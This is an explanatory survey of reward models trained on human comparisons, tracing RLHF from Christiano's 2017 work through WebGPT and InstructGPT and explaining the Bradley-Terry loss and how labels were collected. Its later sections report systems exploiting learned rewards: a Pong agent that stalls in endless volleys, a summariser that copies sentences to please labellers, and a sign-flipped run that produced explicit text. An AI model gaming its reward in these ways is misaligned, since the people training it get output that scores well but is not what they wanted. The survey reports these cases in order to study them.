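# Reward models trained on human preferences, from early deep reinforcement learning to WebGPT and InstructGPT, and the LLM judges that followed

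## What a reward model is and where this line of work came from

A reward model is a neural network that takes a task and an attempt at it and returns one number, higher when people are more likely to prefer the attempt. Researchers build these networks for tasks where people can recognize a good result but cannot write a formula for it, and often cannot easily demonstrate it. They show people pairs of attempts, record which ones they prefer, train the network to predict those choices, and then use its scores in place of human judgments. Using the scores to train another model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Between 2017 and 2022, a short series of papers, mostly from OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, extended the idea from video games to general-purpose assistants.

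*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of training a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. Any formula for success would have to use the robot's sensor readings, and a rough formula often produces a robot that scores well without doing what its owner wanted. When there is no good formula, people usually demonstrate the task instead, but this doesn't work when the robot's body is nothing like a person's. One of the paper's tasks was a backflip by Hopper, a one-legged simulated robot. People can't show Hopper how to move its joints, but they can watch two short clips and pick the one that looks more like a backflip.

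Writing poses the same problem. For years researchers scored machine summaries with ROUGE, which counts how many word sequences from a human-written reference summary appear in the machine's version. Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, pointed out that ROUGE can rank whole systems over many documents but can hardly distinguish a good summary of one article from a mediocre one. A training procedure needs that finer distinction.

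Reward modeling depends on two assumptions, which Leike, Krueger and colleagues set out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). The first is that a network can learn what people intend accurately enough, and the second is that for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They noted that the second assumption can fail for yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer can be as hard as finding it. They argued that a user can get around this by also asking for an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to write. They did not claim that either assumption would hold as tasks grew harder.

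### One post, two summaries

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, printed a post from a dating-advice forum on Reddit, a discussion site. A 20-year-old has a first date the next day with someone he met at a festival. They will cycle half an hour to the beach, and he would like tips. Two of their models summarised it:

- Summary A mentions a date at the beach with a girl he met a few days ago, and asks what to bring and what to do.
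- Summary B mentions his first ever date, tomorrow, cycling to the beach. It asks for the same tips and adds that he is nervous and excited.

Summary A keeps the detail that he met her only a few days ago but omits that this is a first date. Summary B does the reverse. Most readers could choose between them in a few seconds, but it is hard to think of a formula that would do so. Suppose a reader picks B.

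The model that writes the summaries is the policy. A policy gives each possible action a probability. A language model's actions are tokens (words or pieces of words), so it gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a text gives the probability of the whole text. For this post, the policy gives one tiny probability to Summary A, another to Summary B, and others to every other string it could write, and training changes those probabilities.

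Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. A pretrained model can plausibly continue a Reddit post, but the continuation may not be a good summary. The usual next step is to fine-tune the model on examples that people wrote, in this case Reddit posts with the summaries their posters attached. The result is the supervised model, also called the SFT model or, where it copies recorded actions, the behaviour-cloning model.

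Stiennon and colleagues explained two limits of training a model to imitate example summaries. The training objective does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym, and it rewards the model for copying careless summaries as well as careful ones.

Reinforcement learning replaces imitation with trial and error. The policy acts and receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm shifts probability towards actions that led to higher rewards. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, the policy gets a prompt, writes a response and receives one reward for the whole response, and then the round ends. The labeller doesn't have to know which words made a response good or bad. Leike and colleagues counted this as an advantage of the method, because the algorithm traces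 a good outcome back to particular choices.

The reward model supplies the number. For text, researchers usually build it from a language model by replacing the last layer, which produces probabilities for the next token, with one that produces a single value. Given the dating post and a summary, it might return 1.3 for Summary B and 0.4 for Summary A. Only the difference between the scores is meaningful, since adding the same constant to every score would leave the ranking unchanged. Leike and colleagues described reward modeling as separating what to achieve, which the reward model encodes, from how to achieve it, which the policy learns.

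One more quantity recurs throughout the literature. A policy that chases a learned score can drift a long way from the model it started as, and researchers measure the drift with the KL divergence. For a prompt x, write π(y|x) for the probability that the new policy gives to output y, and ρ(y|x) for the probability under the starting model. Then

KL(π, ρ) = the average of log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)] over outputs y drawn from π.

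If the new policy makes Summary B ten times as likely as the starting model did, that summary contributes the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues set it at 10 nats for one task in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). A typical output was then around 22,000 times as likely under the new policy as under the old one (e to the power 10), though that factor accumulated over a couple of dozen tokens.

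### The pipeline

With those terms in place the procedure has four steps.

1. Sample outputs. One or more policies write several responses to each prompt. Stiennon and colleagues drew summaries from the current policy, the supervised model and other baselines, and mixed in the summaries that the original posters had written.
2. Collect comparisons. A labeller, a person hired for the purpose, reads the post and both summaries and picks one. The stored record holds the post, Summary A, Summary B and the choice of B.
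3. Fit the reward model. Training adjusts the network until its scores agree with the labellers' choices as often as possible, through a loss function that turns the gap between two scores into a probability of being chosen.
4. Use the scores, either to train the policy or to select among its outputs.

During training, the policy writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy to raise the expected score. From 2019 on, the algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which changes the policy in small steps. When the policy was a language model, a penalty for its KL divergence from the starting model was also subtracted from the score, to discourage it from moving far from that model.

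A reward model can select answers without further training of the policy. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) sampled 4, 16 or 64 answers to a question and kept the one with the highest reward model score, a method called best-of-n or rejection sampling. This takes more computation for each answer.

After either use researchers can go round again, sampling from the improved policy and sending the new outputs to labellers.

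Researchers train a reward model mainly because there are too many outputs for people to judge. Ziegler and colleagues ran two million training episodes, each producing an output that needed a score, and had 5,000 human choices to learn from for their simpler tasks. Ouyang and colleagues ran 256,000 episodes. Paying people to judge every output while the training run waited was not feasible. With a reward model, the policy is trained on predictions of what a particular group of people would choose. Ouyang and colleagues said that their method fits a model to the stated preferences of their labellers and researchers, and they did not claim to have captured human values in general.

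### Five papers

| Year | Paper | Task | Model size | Comparisons | Use of the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Christiano and colleagues | Atari games and simulated robots | Small networks of a few layers | 700 per robot task, 5,500 per game | Training |
| 2019 | Ziegler and colleagues | Continuing text in a given style; summaries | 774 million parameters (GPT-2) | 5,000 for style, 60,000 for summaries | Training with PPO |
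| 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries of Reddit posts | 1.3 and 6.7 billion | 64,832 | Training with PPO; best-of-n in side experiments |
| 2021 | Nakano and colleagues (WebGPT) | Long answers to questions, written with a web browser | 760 million, 13 and 175 billion | About 21,500 | Best-of-n and training with PPO |
| 2022 | Ouyang and colleagues (InstructGPT) | Following written instructions | Policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion; reward model of 6 billion | Rankings for 33,207 training prompts | Training with PPO |

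The unit in the comparisons column changes from row to row, so the numbers are not directly comparable. In 2017 a comparison was a choice between two video clips, each a second or two long. Ziegler and colleagues asked for the best of four texts, so each label gives more information than a choice between two. About 16,000 of the WebGPT comparisons trained the final reward models, and the team kept the rest for evaluation. The InstructGPT figure is the number of prompts. Labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, so the number of pairs is roughly ten times the number in the table.

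The reward models changed a good deal between the first two rows. Christiano and colleagues used a network with two layers of 64 units for the robots and a stack of four small image-processing layers for the games. Their networks scored each moment of play, and a clip's score was the sum over its moments. Judging a summary requires understanding it, so Ziegler and colleagues started their reward model from GPT-2, the same language model that served as the policy, and gave each text a single score.

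Meanwhile, the outputs grew longer and the tasks more varied. In the 2019 style tasks, the model continued a text for 24 tokens, and Stiennon and colleagues kept summaries under 48 tokens. WebGPT wrote paragraphs with references. Most of InstructGPT's prompts came from customers of OpenAI's API, who wanted stories, brainstorming, chat and much else. Summarisation, the only task Stiennon and colleagues had focused on two years earlier, made up 4.2% of the prompts.

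Much of this work came from one circle of people. Paul Christiano is an author of four of the five papers, and the acknowledgements of the fifth, WebGPT, credit him and Beth Barnes with suggesting the project. The 2017 paper was a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and the other four came from OpenAI alone. RLHF has since become one method among several. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) places it within a longer sequence called post-training, alongside supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable results.

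### What came before, and who did the judging

Fitting a score to comparisons is an older idea than any of this work. Stiennon and colleagues traced their reward model to learning to rank, a branch of search-engine research that fits a scoring function to people's ratings of results or to their clicks. Reinforcement learning from preferences also had its own literature, which Zhang, Torabi and colleagues surveyed in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019). Some earlier methods learned a policy directly from preferences, and others learned a reward function first. The two that Christiano and colleagues followed most closely worked in small settings with hand-coded task features. For language, Böhm and colleagues fitted a reward to human ratings of 2,500 news summaries and trained summarisers against it. They published in the same month as Ziegler and colleagues.

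LLM judges now do much of the scoring that people once did. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score or compare outputs, and it usually answers in text. *Many Voices, One Reward* and similar recent work distinguish judges from the older scalar reward models. In the taxonomy of *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), a judge is an off-the-shelf model with no training for the task, while a scalar reward model maps each response to one number. Lambert, however, treats judges as a type of reward model, under generative reward modelling.

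None of the five papers used such a judge. People, most of them contractors, compared the clips, summaries and answers, and the researchers did the comparisons for some of the 2017 robot tasks. Programs replaced the labeller only in controlled tests where the researchers wanted to know the true reward. Christiano and colleagues used a program that read the real score of the game or robot task and always chose the clip with the higher score. Ziegler and colleagues used a small classifier, trained on Amazon reviews, that chose whichever text it rated more positive.

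## How comparisons become a score

A stored comparison records only that a labeller chose Summary B over Summary A, with no score for either. To get scores from thousands of these comparisons, researchers assume a formula that turns two scores into the chance of each choice, then adjust the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. All five papers used a version of a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

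Lambert starts from strengths. Give every output a positive strength p, and let the chance that B beats A be B's share of the total:

P(B beats A) = p(B) / (p(A) + p(B))

An output three times as strong as its rival wins three times out of four. A network's output can be negative and a strength can't, so the next step is to write each strength as an exponential, p = e^r, and call r the score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^r(B) leaves

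P(B beats A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(B) − r(A))) = σ(r(B) − r(A))

Here σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If Summary B scores 1.3 and Summary A scores 0.4, the gap is 0.9 and the formula gives a 71% chance that a labeller picks B.

The loss for one comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the labeller's actual choice.

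| Gap | Predicted chance that the higher-scored output wins | Loss if it wins | Loss if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.01 | 5.01 |

After each comparison, training pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down, with a force equal to the probability the formula gave the other result. At a gap of 1, a labeller who agrees with the scores widens the gap with a force of 0.27, and one who disagrees narrows it with a force of 0.73. If 73 labellers in 100 pick B, the pushes cancel at that gap. The gap therefore settles at the logarithm of the odds that people choose one output over the other. In this example the average loss is then 0.58, and no scores can lower it because the labellers disagree.

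*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on score differences. Christiano and colleagues compared it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. The two scales differ only in their units. A reward gap of 1 is about 174 Elo points, and a 400-point Elo lead, which means odds of ten to one, is a reward gap of 2.3.

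A chess rating is a stored number that is updated after each game. Regular players play many games, but summaries are compared far less often. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasted two uses of the formula. A public leaderboard that ranks chatbots had 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, an average of more than 26,000 per model. In a typical reward-modelling dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, so N responses give N/2 comparisons. Estimating a separate score for each response would take at least on the order of N log N comparisons, and the responses that matter most don't exist yet when the labellers make theirs. The score therefore has to be computed from the text itself. Sports statisticians had the same trouble with new teams, and by 1973 they were predicting a team's strength from its features.

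### From language model to scorer

A reward model gets its features from a language model. Ziegler and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 that condenses its input text into 1,280 numbers. They replaced its last layer with a randomly initialised one that computes a single weighted sum of those numbers. The other layers started with the weights from GPT-2's training to predict text.

Stiennon and colleagues did the same with their supervised model, which had already learned to write summaries. Nakano and colleagues started from their behaviour-cloning model, and their reward model took as input a question and an answer with its references. Ouyang and colleagues described the same method in the body of their paper, but their final reward model started from a GPT-3 they had fine-tuned on public datasets, mostly of reading comprehension and question answering. They said this was for historical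 reasons and got similar results when they started from the plain GPT-3 or the supervised model. They also tried reward models of 175 billion parameters, which could reach a lower loss on held-out data. But training these was less stable, and using them greatly increased the compute needed for the later reinforcement learning, so they used one model of 6 billion parameters for policies of every size.

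To learn from a comparison, the network scores the post with Summary B, then uses the same weights to score the post with Summary A. The loss is calculated from the difference between the two scores, and the weights are corrected through both readings. After training, the network needs only one summary at a time. Ziegler et al. and Ouyang et al. (the InstructGPT team) both went through their data only once. Ouyang et al. found that further passes quickly led to overfitting, in which the model fits its training examples more closely but does worse on new ones. They also found that changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference.

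### Variants of the loss

Christiano and colleagues added up the rewards of a clip's moments, giving each moment the same weight. This amounts to assuming that a labeller doesn't care when in the clip something good happens.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also assumes that a labeller answers at random 10% of the time. The predicted probability becomes 0.9 × σ(gap) + 0.05, which stays between 5% and 95%. The paper's reason is that people make mistakes at a constant rate, however obvious the better clip is. In the plain formula, the chance of a mistake shrinks towards zero as the gap between the scores grows, so a careless click on an obvious pair has a large effect. At a gap of 5, a contrary answer gives a loss of 5.01 under the plain formula and 2.88 under the adjusted one, and the gradient pushing the two scores together is about a ninth as large. The losses in the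 later papers don't include this adjustment.

Labellers sometimes can't choose between two outputs. Christiano and colleagues and Nakano and colleagues counted a tie as half a vote for each output, so the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal. Christiano and colleagues also excluded pairs that labellers called incomparable. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged labellers to tie outputs of similar quality but dropped the tied pairs before training, which loses the information that the two outputs were about equally good.

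Ziegler and colleagues had labellers choose among four texts so that each reading of the prompt covered more options. The predicted chance of picking a text with score r is e^r divided by the sum of e^r over all four. If the scores are 1.3, 0.4, 0 and −0.5, the chances are 54%, 22%, 15% and 9%. The odds between the top two are 2.5 to one, the same as if the labeller saw only those two. With two options, the formula is Bradley and Terry's. The labeller's choice doesn't show how they would rank the other three texts.

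Ouyang and colleagues collected full rankings of the responses to each prompt. Ranking K responses gives K(K − 1)/2 pairs, or 36 for the longest rankings, which had nine responses. At first they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, and the model overfitted in a single pass. The pairs from one ranking are highly correlated, and each response appears in K − 1 of them, so one pass could update the model on the same response up to eight separate times. They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt together as one element of a training batch and dividing their summed loss by the number of pairs. The network then scores each of nine responses once, instead of running again for each of the 36 pairs. The model stopped overfitting, and its accuracy on held-out comparisons improved considerably. With 64 prompts to a batch, one update could use up to 2,304 comparisons, though far fewer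 independent judgments.

### Scores are fixed only within a prompt

Adding 100 to the score of every summary of the dating post changes neither the loss nor the ranking. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) proves that adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt also preserves the loss, the accuracy on pairs and the ranking within each prompt.

If c(x) is any function of the prompt x alone, adding it to the reward r(x, y) for each output y doesn't change any comparison, because c(x) cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The labellers only compared outputs for the same prompt, so their answers don't show whether a 1.3 on one prompt is better than a 0.9 on another.

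Four of the papers normalised their scores before using them. Christiano and colleagues gave the rewards a mean of zero and a constant spread. Ziegler and colleagues set the mean to 0 and the variance to 1 over the starting model's outputs. Stiennon and colleagues set the average score of the reference summaries to 0, and Ouyang and colleagues set the average score of the labellers' own demonstrations to 0. Setting the average gives the scores a convenient zero, but it subtracts the same number from every score on every prompt, so the offsets between prompts remain. A summary that scores 0 therefore matches the average reference score across the whole dataset, but may be far better or far worse than the reference for its own post. Changing the spread also stretches or shrinks the gaps between scores, so a gap of 1 no longer means a 73% chance that the higher-scoring output is preferred.

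This matters when keeping the best 30% of a mixed collection or rejecting every answer below a cutoff, but not when picking the best of several answers to one question.

In practice, the offsets carry some information but are not reliable. A network reads the prompt and response together, so c(x) depends on what the network has learned about prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated four responses to each prompt for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and kept the 30% of responses that a reward model scored highest. With six different reward models, the kept responses had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, against 2.83 for a random choice. The researchers then subtracted from each score the average for its prompt, estimated on separate responses. This does not change the rankings within a prompt, but the average rating of the kept responses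 fell by 0.07 to 0.33. It fell by at least 0.15 for the three models trained only on pairwise preferences, so their offsets carried information even though their training loss did not depend on the offsets.

On a successor dataset, HelpSteer2, average human ratings barely differed between prompts, but 34% to 64% of the variation in the same models' scores was between prompts. Most of that variation can't reflect anything the raters saw. Getting dependable offsets requires training on something other than pairs. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski added each prompt's average rating as a training target for a small model, the responses it selected across prompts were rated 0.12 points higher, but its accuracy within prompts was slightly lower (75.3% against 76.1%).

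### What the formula assumes about people

Sun and colleagues complained that the RLHF papers had never stated what must be true of labellers for the Bradley-Terry formula to hold, and they supplied a derivation. It assumes that each response has one true score, and that a labeller perceives that score plus a personal error and picks whichever response seems higher. If the difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution, the result is the Bradley-Terry formula. If it follows a normal distribution, the result is a model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927. The two curves are nearly the same shape after rescaling, so the choice between them matters little compared with the other assumptions.

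One assumption is that labellers' disagreement depends only on the gap between the two outputs' scores. Suppose labellers split 73 to 27 over two jokes because their tastes differ, and 73 to 27 over two long proofs because many of them couldn't follow the arguments. Both pairs get a gap of 1. A gap therefore mixes how much better one output is with how reliably people notice the difference. The 10% allowance in the 2017 loss accounts for some errors that don't depend on the gap.

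The formula also assumes that all labellers share one scale. Suppose ten labellers each compare every pair among three summaries. Six rank them A, B, C, and the other four rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by six votes to four, so the majority favours A. But B beats C by ten votes to none, which raises B's score. Fitting the formula to these thirty votes gives B a score of 0.3, A a score of 0 and C a score of −1.2. The reward model therefore puts B first and predicts that 58% of labellers would choose it over A, when only 40% do.

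This example illustrates a general result, which *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) credits to Siththaranjan and colleagues. The fit ranks outputs by their overall share of wins, as a Borda count would, and this voting rule can pass over the majority's favourite. The paper also reports a defence by Xiao and colleagues, that the method does respect pairwise majorities when a single evaluator labels each comparison. The example above does not meet that condition because it has ten votes on each pair. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the outcome a hidden social welfare function, meaning a rule for weighing people's interests that nobody chose on purpose. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), the two camps cannot be recovered afterwards from ordinary comparisons, only from rankings of three or more responses.

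Single scores also rule out cycles. Suppose a labeller picks the more accurate of two summaries when their lengths are close, and the shorter one otherwise. If A is slightly longer than B but more accurate, B is slightly longer than C but more accurate, and C is much shorter than A, then the labeller prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No three scores can reproduce these preferences, because r(A) would have to exceed r(B), r(B) exceed r(C), and r(C) exceed r(A). InstructGPT asked labellers for rankings, which hide such cycles without resolving them, because a ranked list can't contain a cycle.

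The formula requires more than the absence of cycles. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives the exact condition for scores to fit perfectly, which is that the log odds must add up to zero around every loop of comparisons. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, each step has log odds of 1, so A has to beat C with log odds of 2, or 88% of the time. If A actually beats C 75% of the time, the majority preferences still rank A over B over C, but no set of scores fits all three percentages.

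### When the assumptions fail

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when the formula doesn't fit people's preferences, training still converges to the closest available fit, measured by the KL divergence between the real and predicted choice probabilities, averaged over the pairs that people compared. The result therefore depends on which pairs the labellers see. In a simulation with preferences that fit the formula, raising the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072 cut the average error in the predicted probabilities from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points. With preferences that didn't fit, the error fell from 10.2 to 6.6 points, and most of the remaining error came from the misfit, which more data can't remove.

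They also looked for a warning sign that a developer could spot in advance. The formula is sure to fit if, for a given prompt, the winning and losing responses come from independent sources, such as one good generator and one bad one. The fit is doubtful when someone has made the preferred response by editing the rejected one, a common way to produce training pairs.

A good fit doesn't guarantee that the scores reflect quality either. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* considers labellers who fall back on a default, such as liking familiar formats or short answers, when they aren't fully attentive. If the default is steady, their comparisons pass the loop test and the formula fits them perfectly. But the scores reverse the ranking that careful reading would have given wherever the default outweighs the difference in quality that the labeller noticed.

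Sun and colleagues defend the practice on more modest grounds. They proved that a network trained with this loss approaches the true scores, up to a constant, as comparisons accumulate, provided that the true scores exist, vary smoothly with the text and generate the choices as the formula assumes. This result addresses the shortage of comparisons per response, but not labellers who break the assumptions. They also argue that selecting outputs requires only the right order, so wrong probabilities do no harm as long as the better output still scores higher. The loop that should have reached 88% and stopped at 75% is harmless by this standard, but the case of the ten labellers is not, because the order was wrong there.

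If a score only needs to put responses in the right order, losses other than Bradley-Terry should work too. Sun and colleagues ignored the pairing, labelled every winner 1 and every loser 0, and trained an ordinary classifier on single responses, using the log odds of its prediction as the score. Across more than 12,000 runs, in which the trained model picked the best of 500 samples, the classifier generally did better than the Bradley-Terry loss, except when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The labels came from existing reward models with artificial noise, and the new models were small ones trained on fixed text features, so the result may not carry over to human labels and full-sized networks.

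Neither loss can represent a cycle. To represent one, a network has to read both outputs at once and predict the winner directly. Such models exist, but *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out that the computation they need grows with the square of the number of candidates. Choosing among 64 answers, as the largest WebGPT model did, takes 64 scores if each answer is scored separately, or 2,016 predictions if every pair is compared. Lambert's textbook still presents the Bradley-Terry loss as the standard way to build a reward model, and calls it a useful approximation that often works well.

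The gap between prompts is easier to address in principle, by asking labellers to compare responses to different prompts. Sun and colleagues found that such pairs trained better reward models than pairs from the same prompt, especially when the responses to each prompt were similar. Their simulated labeller could make these comparisons easily because it was itself a reward model and could score any text. A human labeller would face harder judgements, such as whether a summary of the dating post is better than a soup recipe written for another prompt.

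## Collecting the comparisons

The scores a reward model learns depend on which pairs people compare, so researchers have to decide which outputs to show, when to show them and how long a labeller should spend on each pair. These decisions varied widely across the five papers. In 2017, while the agent was still learning, a contractor watched two clips and chose one in a few seconds. In 2021, a WebGPT labeller followed a seven-step procedure that took about ten minutes.

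### Three processes at once

Christiano and colleagues ran three processes asynchronously. In the first, the agent played a game or moved a simulated robot, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to collect more of the predicted reward. The second showed a person pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and the person picked one from each pair. The third kept refitting the reward model to the person's choices. As a result, the reward kept changing while the agent trained on it, and the person kept seeing new behaviour.

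Before comparing clips from a game, contractors played it for five minutes. For each pair of clips, the researchers asked them to "select the one in which better things happen", judging only the events in the clip and ignoring how the agent had got there. Contractors pressed the left or right arrow key to choose a clip, up for a tie and down for "can't tell". Each comparison took three to five seconds on average, and a whole task took between 30 minutes and five hours of contractors' time.

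The contractors also had a guide to which clip was better. For Hopper, the robot's centre should move to the right, and if two clips were about equal on that, the one with the higher centre was better. Such a guide is nearly a reward function in words, so on the standard tasks the experiments tested whether comparisons could convey a goal that the researchers already had. The researchers could check the outcome against the task's real reward, which the agent never saw. To keep that reward from leaking through, they blacked out the score on the game screens. They also hid the ends of episodes, because a robot whose run stops whenever it falls over can learn from that alone that falling is bad.

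With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on the eight robot tasks. Depending on the task, a human label was between half as useful and just as useful as a label from the program that reads the true reward. On the Ant robot, human labels worked clearly better than the program's. The researchers had asked people to prefer clips where the robot stood upright, which helped it learn to move. The task's own reward included a bonus for staying upright, but this helped less. With 1,400 labels from the program, the agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the learned reward is easier to learn from because it rewards behaviour that usually comes just before success.

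The seven Atari games were harder. With labels from the program, agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, learned more slowly on Seaquest and Qbert, and improved but never caught up on Space Invaders and Breakout. Agents trained on 5,500 human labels per game usually did as well as, or slightly worse than, agents trained on the same number of labels from the program, and often about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer of the program's labels. Possible reasons include contractors' mistakes, differences between contractors who labelled the same run, and irregular working hours, which concentrated the labels in a few stretches of training.

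Two games stood out. On Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. On Enduro, a racing game, human labels beat the same learning algorithm trained on the real score. An agent that drives at random rarely overtakes anyone, so the score gives it little to learn from, but contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing a car. Each result with human labels comes from a single run, while the others are averages of three or five runs, so small differences between them mean little.

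No reward function existed for the backflip, but Hopper, a simulated robot, learned to flip, land upright and repeat from 900 comparisons collected in under an hour. Another simulated robot, Half-Cheetah, learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an Enduro agent learned from about 1,300 to stay level with other cars instead of passing them. The researchers labelled the comparisons for these three tasks themselves. The results show that people who know exactly what they want can teach it through comparisons, but not that a hired stranger could do so from written instructions.

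The comparisons took little human attention. An Atari agent trained for 50 million steps, and 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips cover about 275,000 steps, or roughly half of one per cent. Christiano and colleagues estimated that a run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labelling at the US minimum wage. Because the two costs were so close, they saw little to gain from cutting the number of labels much further.

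### Taking the system apart

The researchers then removed one part of the system at a time. These tests used labels from the program, 700 for each robot task and about 5,500 for each game, so human error did not affect the results.

One of the worst failures came from collecting all the labels at the start of training, when the agent was still acting more or less at random. On Pong, a table-tennis game, a reward model trained on clips of this early play sometimes led the agent to avoid losing points without trying to win any. The agent played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of shots. The program had labelled every pair correctly. But the early clips presumably contained no such volleys, since the agent couldn't yet play them, so the reward model had no comparison from which to learn that a volley is worth less than a point.

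Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns, though they collected much of it early. For each robot task, a quarter of the comparisons were of an untrained agent's behavior, and the researchers asked for new comparisons less often as training went on.

They also tested their method of choosing which clips to show. The system had three reward models, each fitted to a different random resample of the comparisons. It drew ten times as many pairs as it needed, had each model predict the winner, and showed the person the pairs on which the predictions varied most. The idea is that the system learns little from an answer all three models already agree on. In some tasks, however, this did worse than picking pairs at random. The researchers called the method a crude approximation and said that ideally they would choose each pair by how useful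 they expected the person's answer to be.

The later papers didn't settle how to choose which comparisons to collect. Ziegler and colleagues listed several ways of choosing informative questions as future work. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that they had no systematic plan for which models to sample from and chose what seemed best at the time. Nakano and colleagues described their sampling as ad hoc.

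The researchers tested clip length only on the robot tasks, where it made a large difference. Reward models trained on single frames would have needed many more comparisons to do as well. Longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on, so the researchers used the shortest clips for which answering time grew in proportion to length.

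Another test replaced comparisons with the true total reward of each clip. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much that the totals were hard to predict. On the games, neither was consistently better. The main reason for using comparisons was that people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently. Ziegler and colleagues found the same with text when they tried ratings from 1 to 10. Two good labellers often used the scale differently, and everyone's ratings drifted as the policy's outputs changed. Ratings also tended to cluster at values such as 7 and 8, and a careless worker who always gave those numbers could pass the quality checks.

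### Labellers who liked copying

Ziegler and colleagues began with the lesson from Pong and labelled their texts online, meaning that people judged the policy's latest outputs while it trained. They set a target for the number of labels they wanted before each of the two million training episodes. With N₀ labels at the start and N in total, the target before episode n was

N₀ + (N − N₀) × (1 − (1 − n/2,000,000)²)

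The formula required three-quarters of the labels gathered during training to be in by the halfway point. Training paused whenever the labellers fell behind. The system retrained the reward model 19 times during the run, each time starting afresh with all the labels collected so far.

Online labels were unnecessary for the style tasks. Labellers were evenly split between policies trained on them and policies trained only on labels for the original model's outputs. For summaries, labellers preferred the online policy on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles, according to the paper's results section, though its introduction gives 71% for Reddit. The researchers could not afford to repeat the runs and warned that results vary considerably between training runs.

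When summarising Reddit posts, the trained policy copied 71% of its sentences whole from the post, and when summarising news articles, it copied 98%. Labellers preferred its summaries to ones written by people for 96% of posts and 84% of articles. But they slightly preferred a simpler baseline that copied the first three sentences of the text, choosing it over the policy's summaries for 55% of posts and 60% of articles.

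The main advantage of copying is accuracy. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, 26 were accurate for Reddit and 29 for news. The supervised model paraphrased, and only 8 of its Reddit summaries and 19 of its news summaries were accurate. It often swapped names or merged sentences that didn't belong together. The researchers told labellers to reject summaries containing information that wasn't in the text but didn't tell them to avoid copying, so the labels rewarded a policy that copied.

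This doesn't explain why labellers so strongly preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the labellers weren't evaluating the quality the researchers had wanted the model to learn. A labeller can work fast by mainly checking whether sentences appear in the source. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* describes this kind of steady default.

Online labelling made the problem hard to spot. The labelling company, Scale AI, mixed in test questions that its trusted workers had already agreed on, and removed people who did badly on them. But the test questions used outputs from the original model, so as the policy changed, workers could tell them apart from its newer outputs. By the time the company identified a poor worker, the reward model might already have trained on that person's choices. The final evaluation used the same pool of labellers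 and instructions, so it could show only that the policy had learned to please those labellers. The researchers called this kind of evaluation "perilous" and printed samples so that readers could judge for themselves.

Another weakness showed up in an overnight training run, when a bug reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. The policy therefore learned to write fluent text that labellers would hate. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the policy soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep, so they found out only after training had finished. They suggested giving every labeller a way to stop a run, like the cord Toyota workers can pull to stop the assembly line.

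"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" recommended a compromise between labelling everything at the start and labelling continuously. Researchers would collect a large batch of comparisons, train a reward model on it, train the policy with that reward model fixed, and then collect another batch from the new policy. Each batch could take as long as the quality checks required.

### Batches and trained labellers

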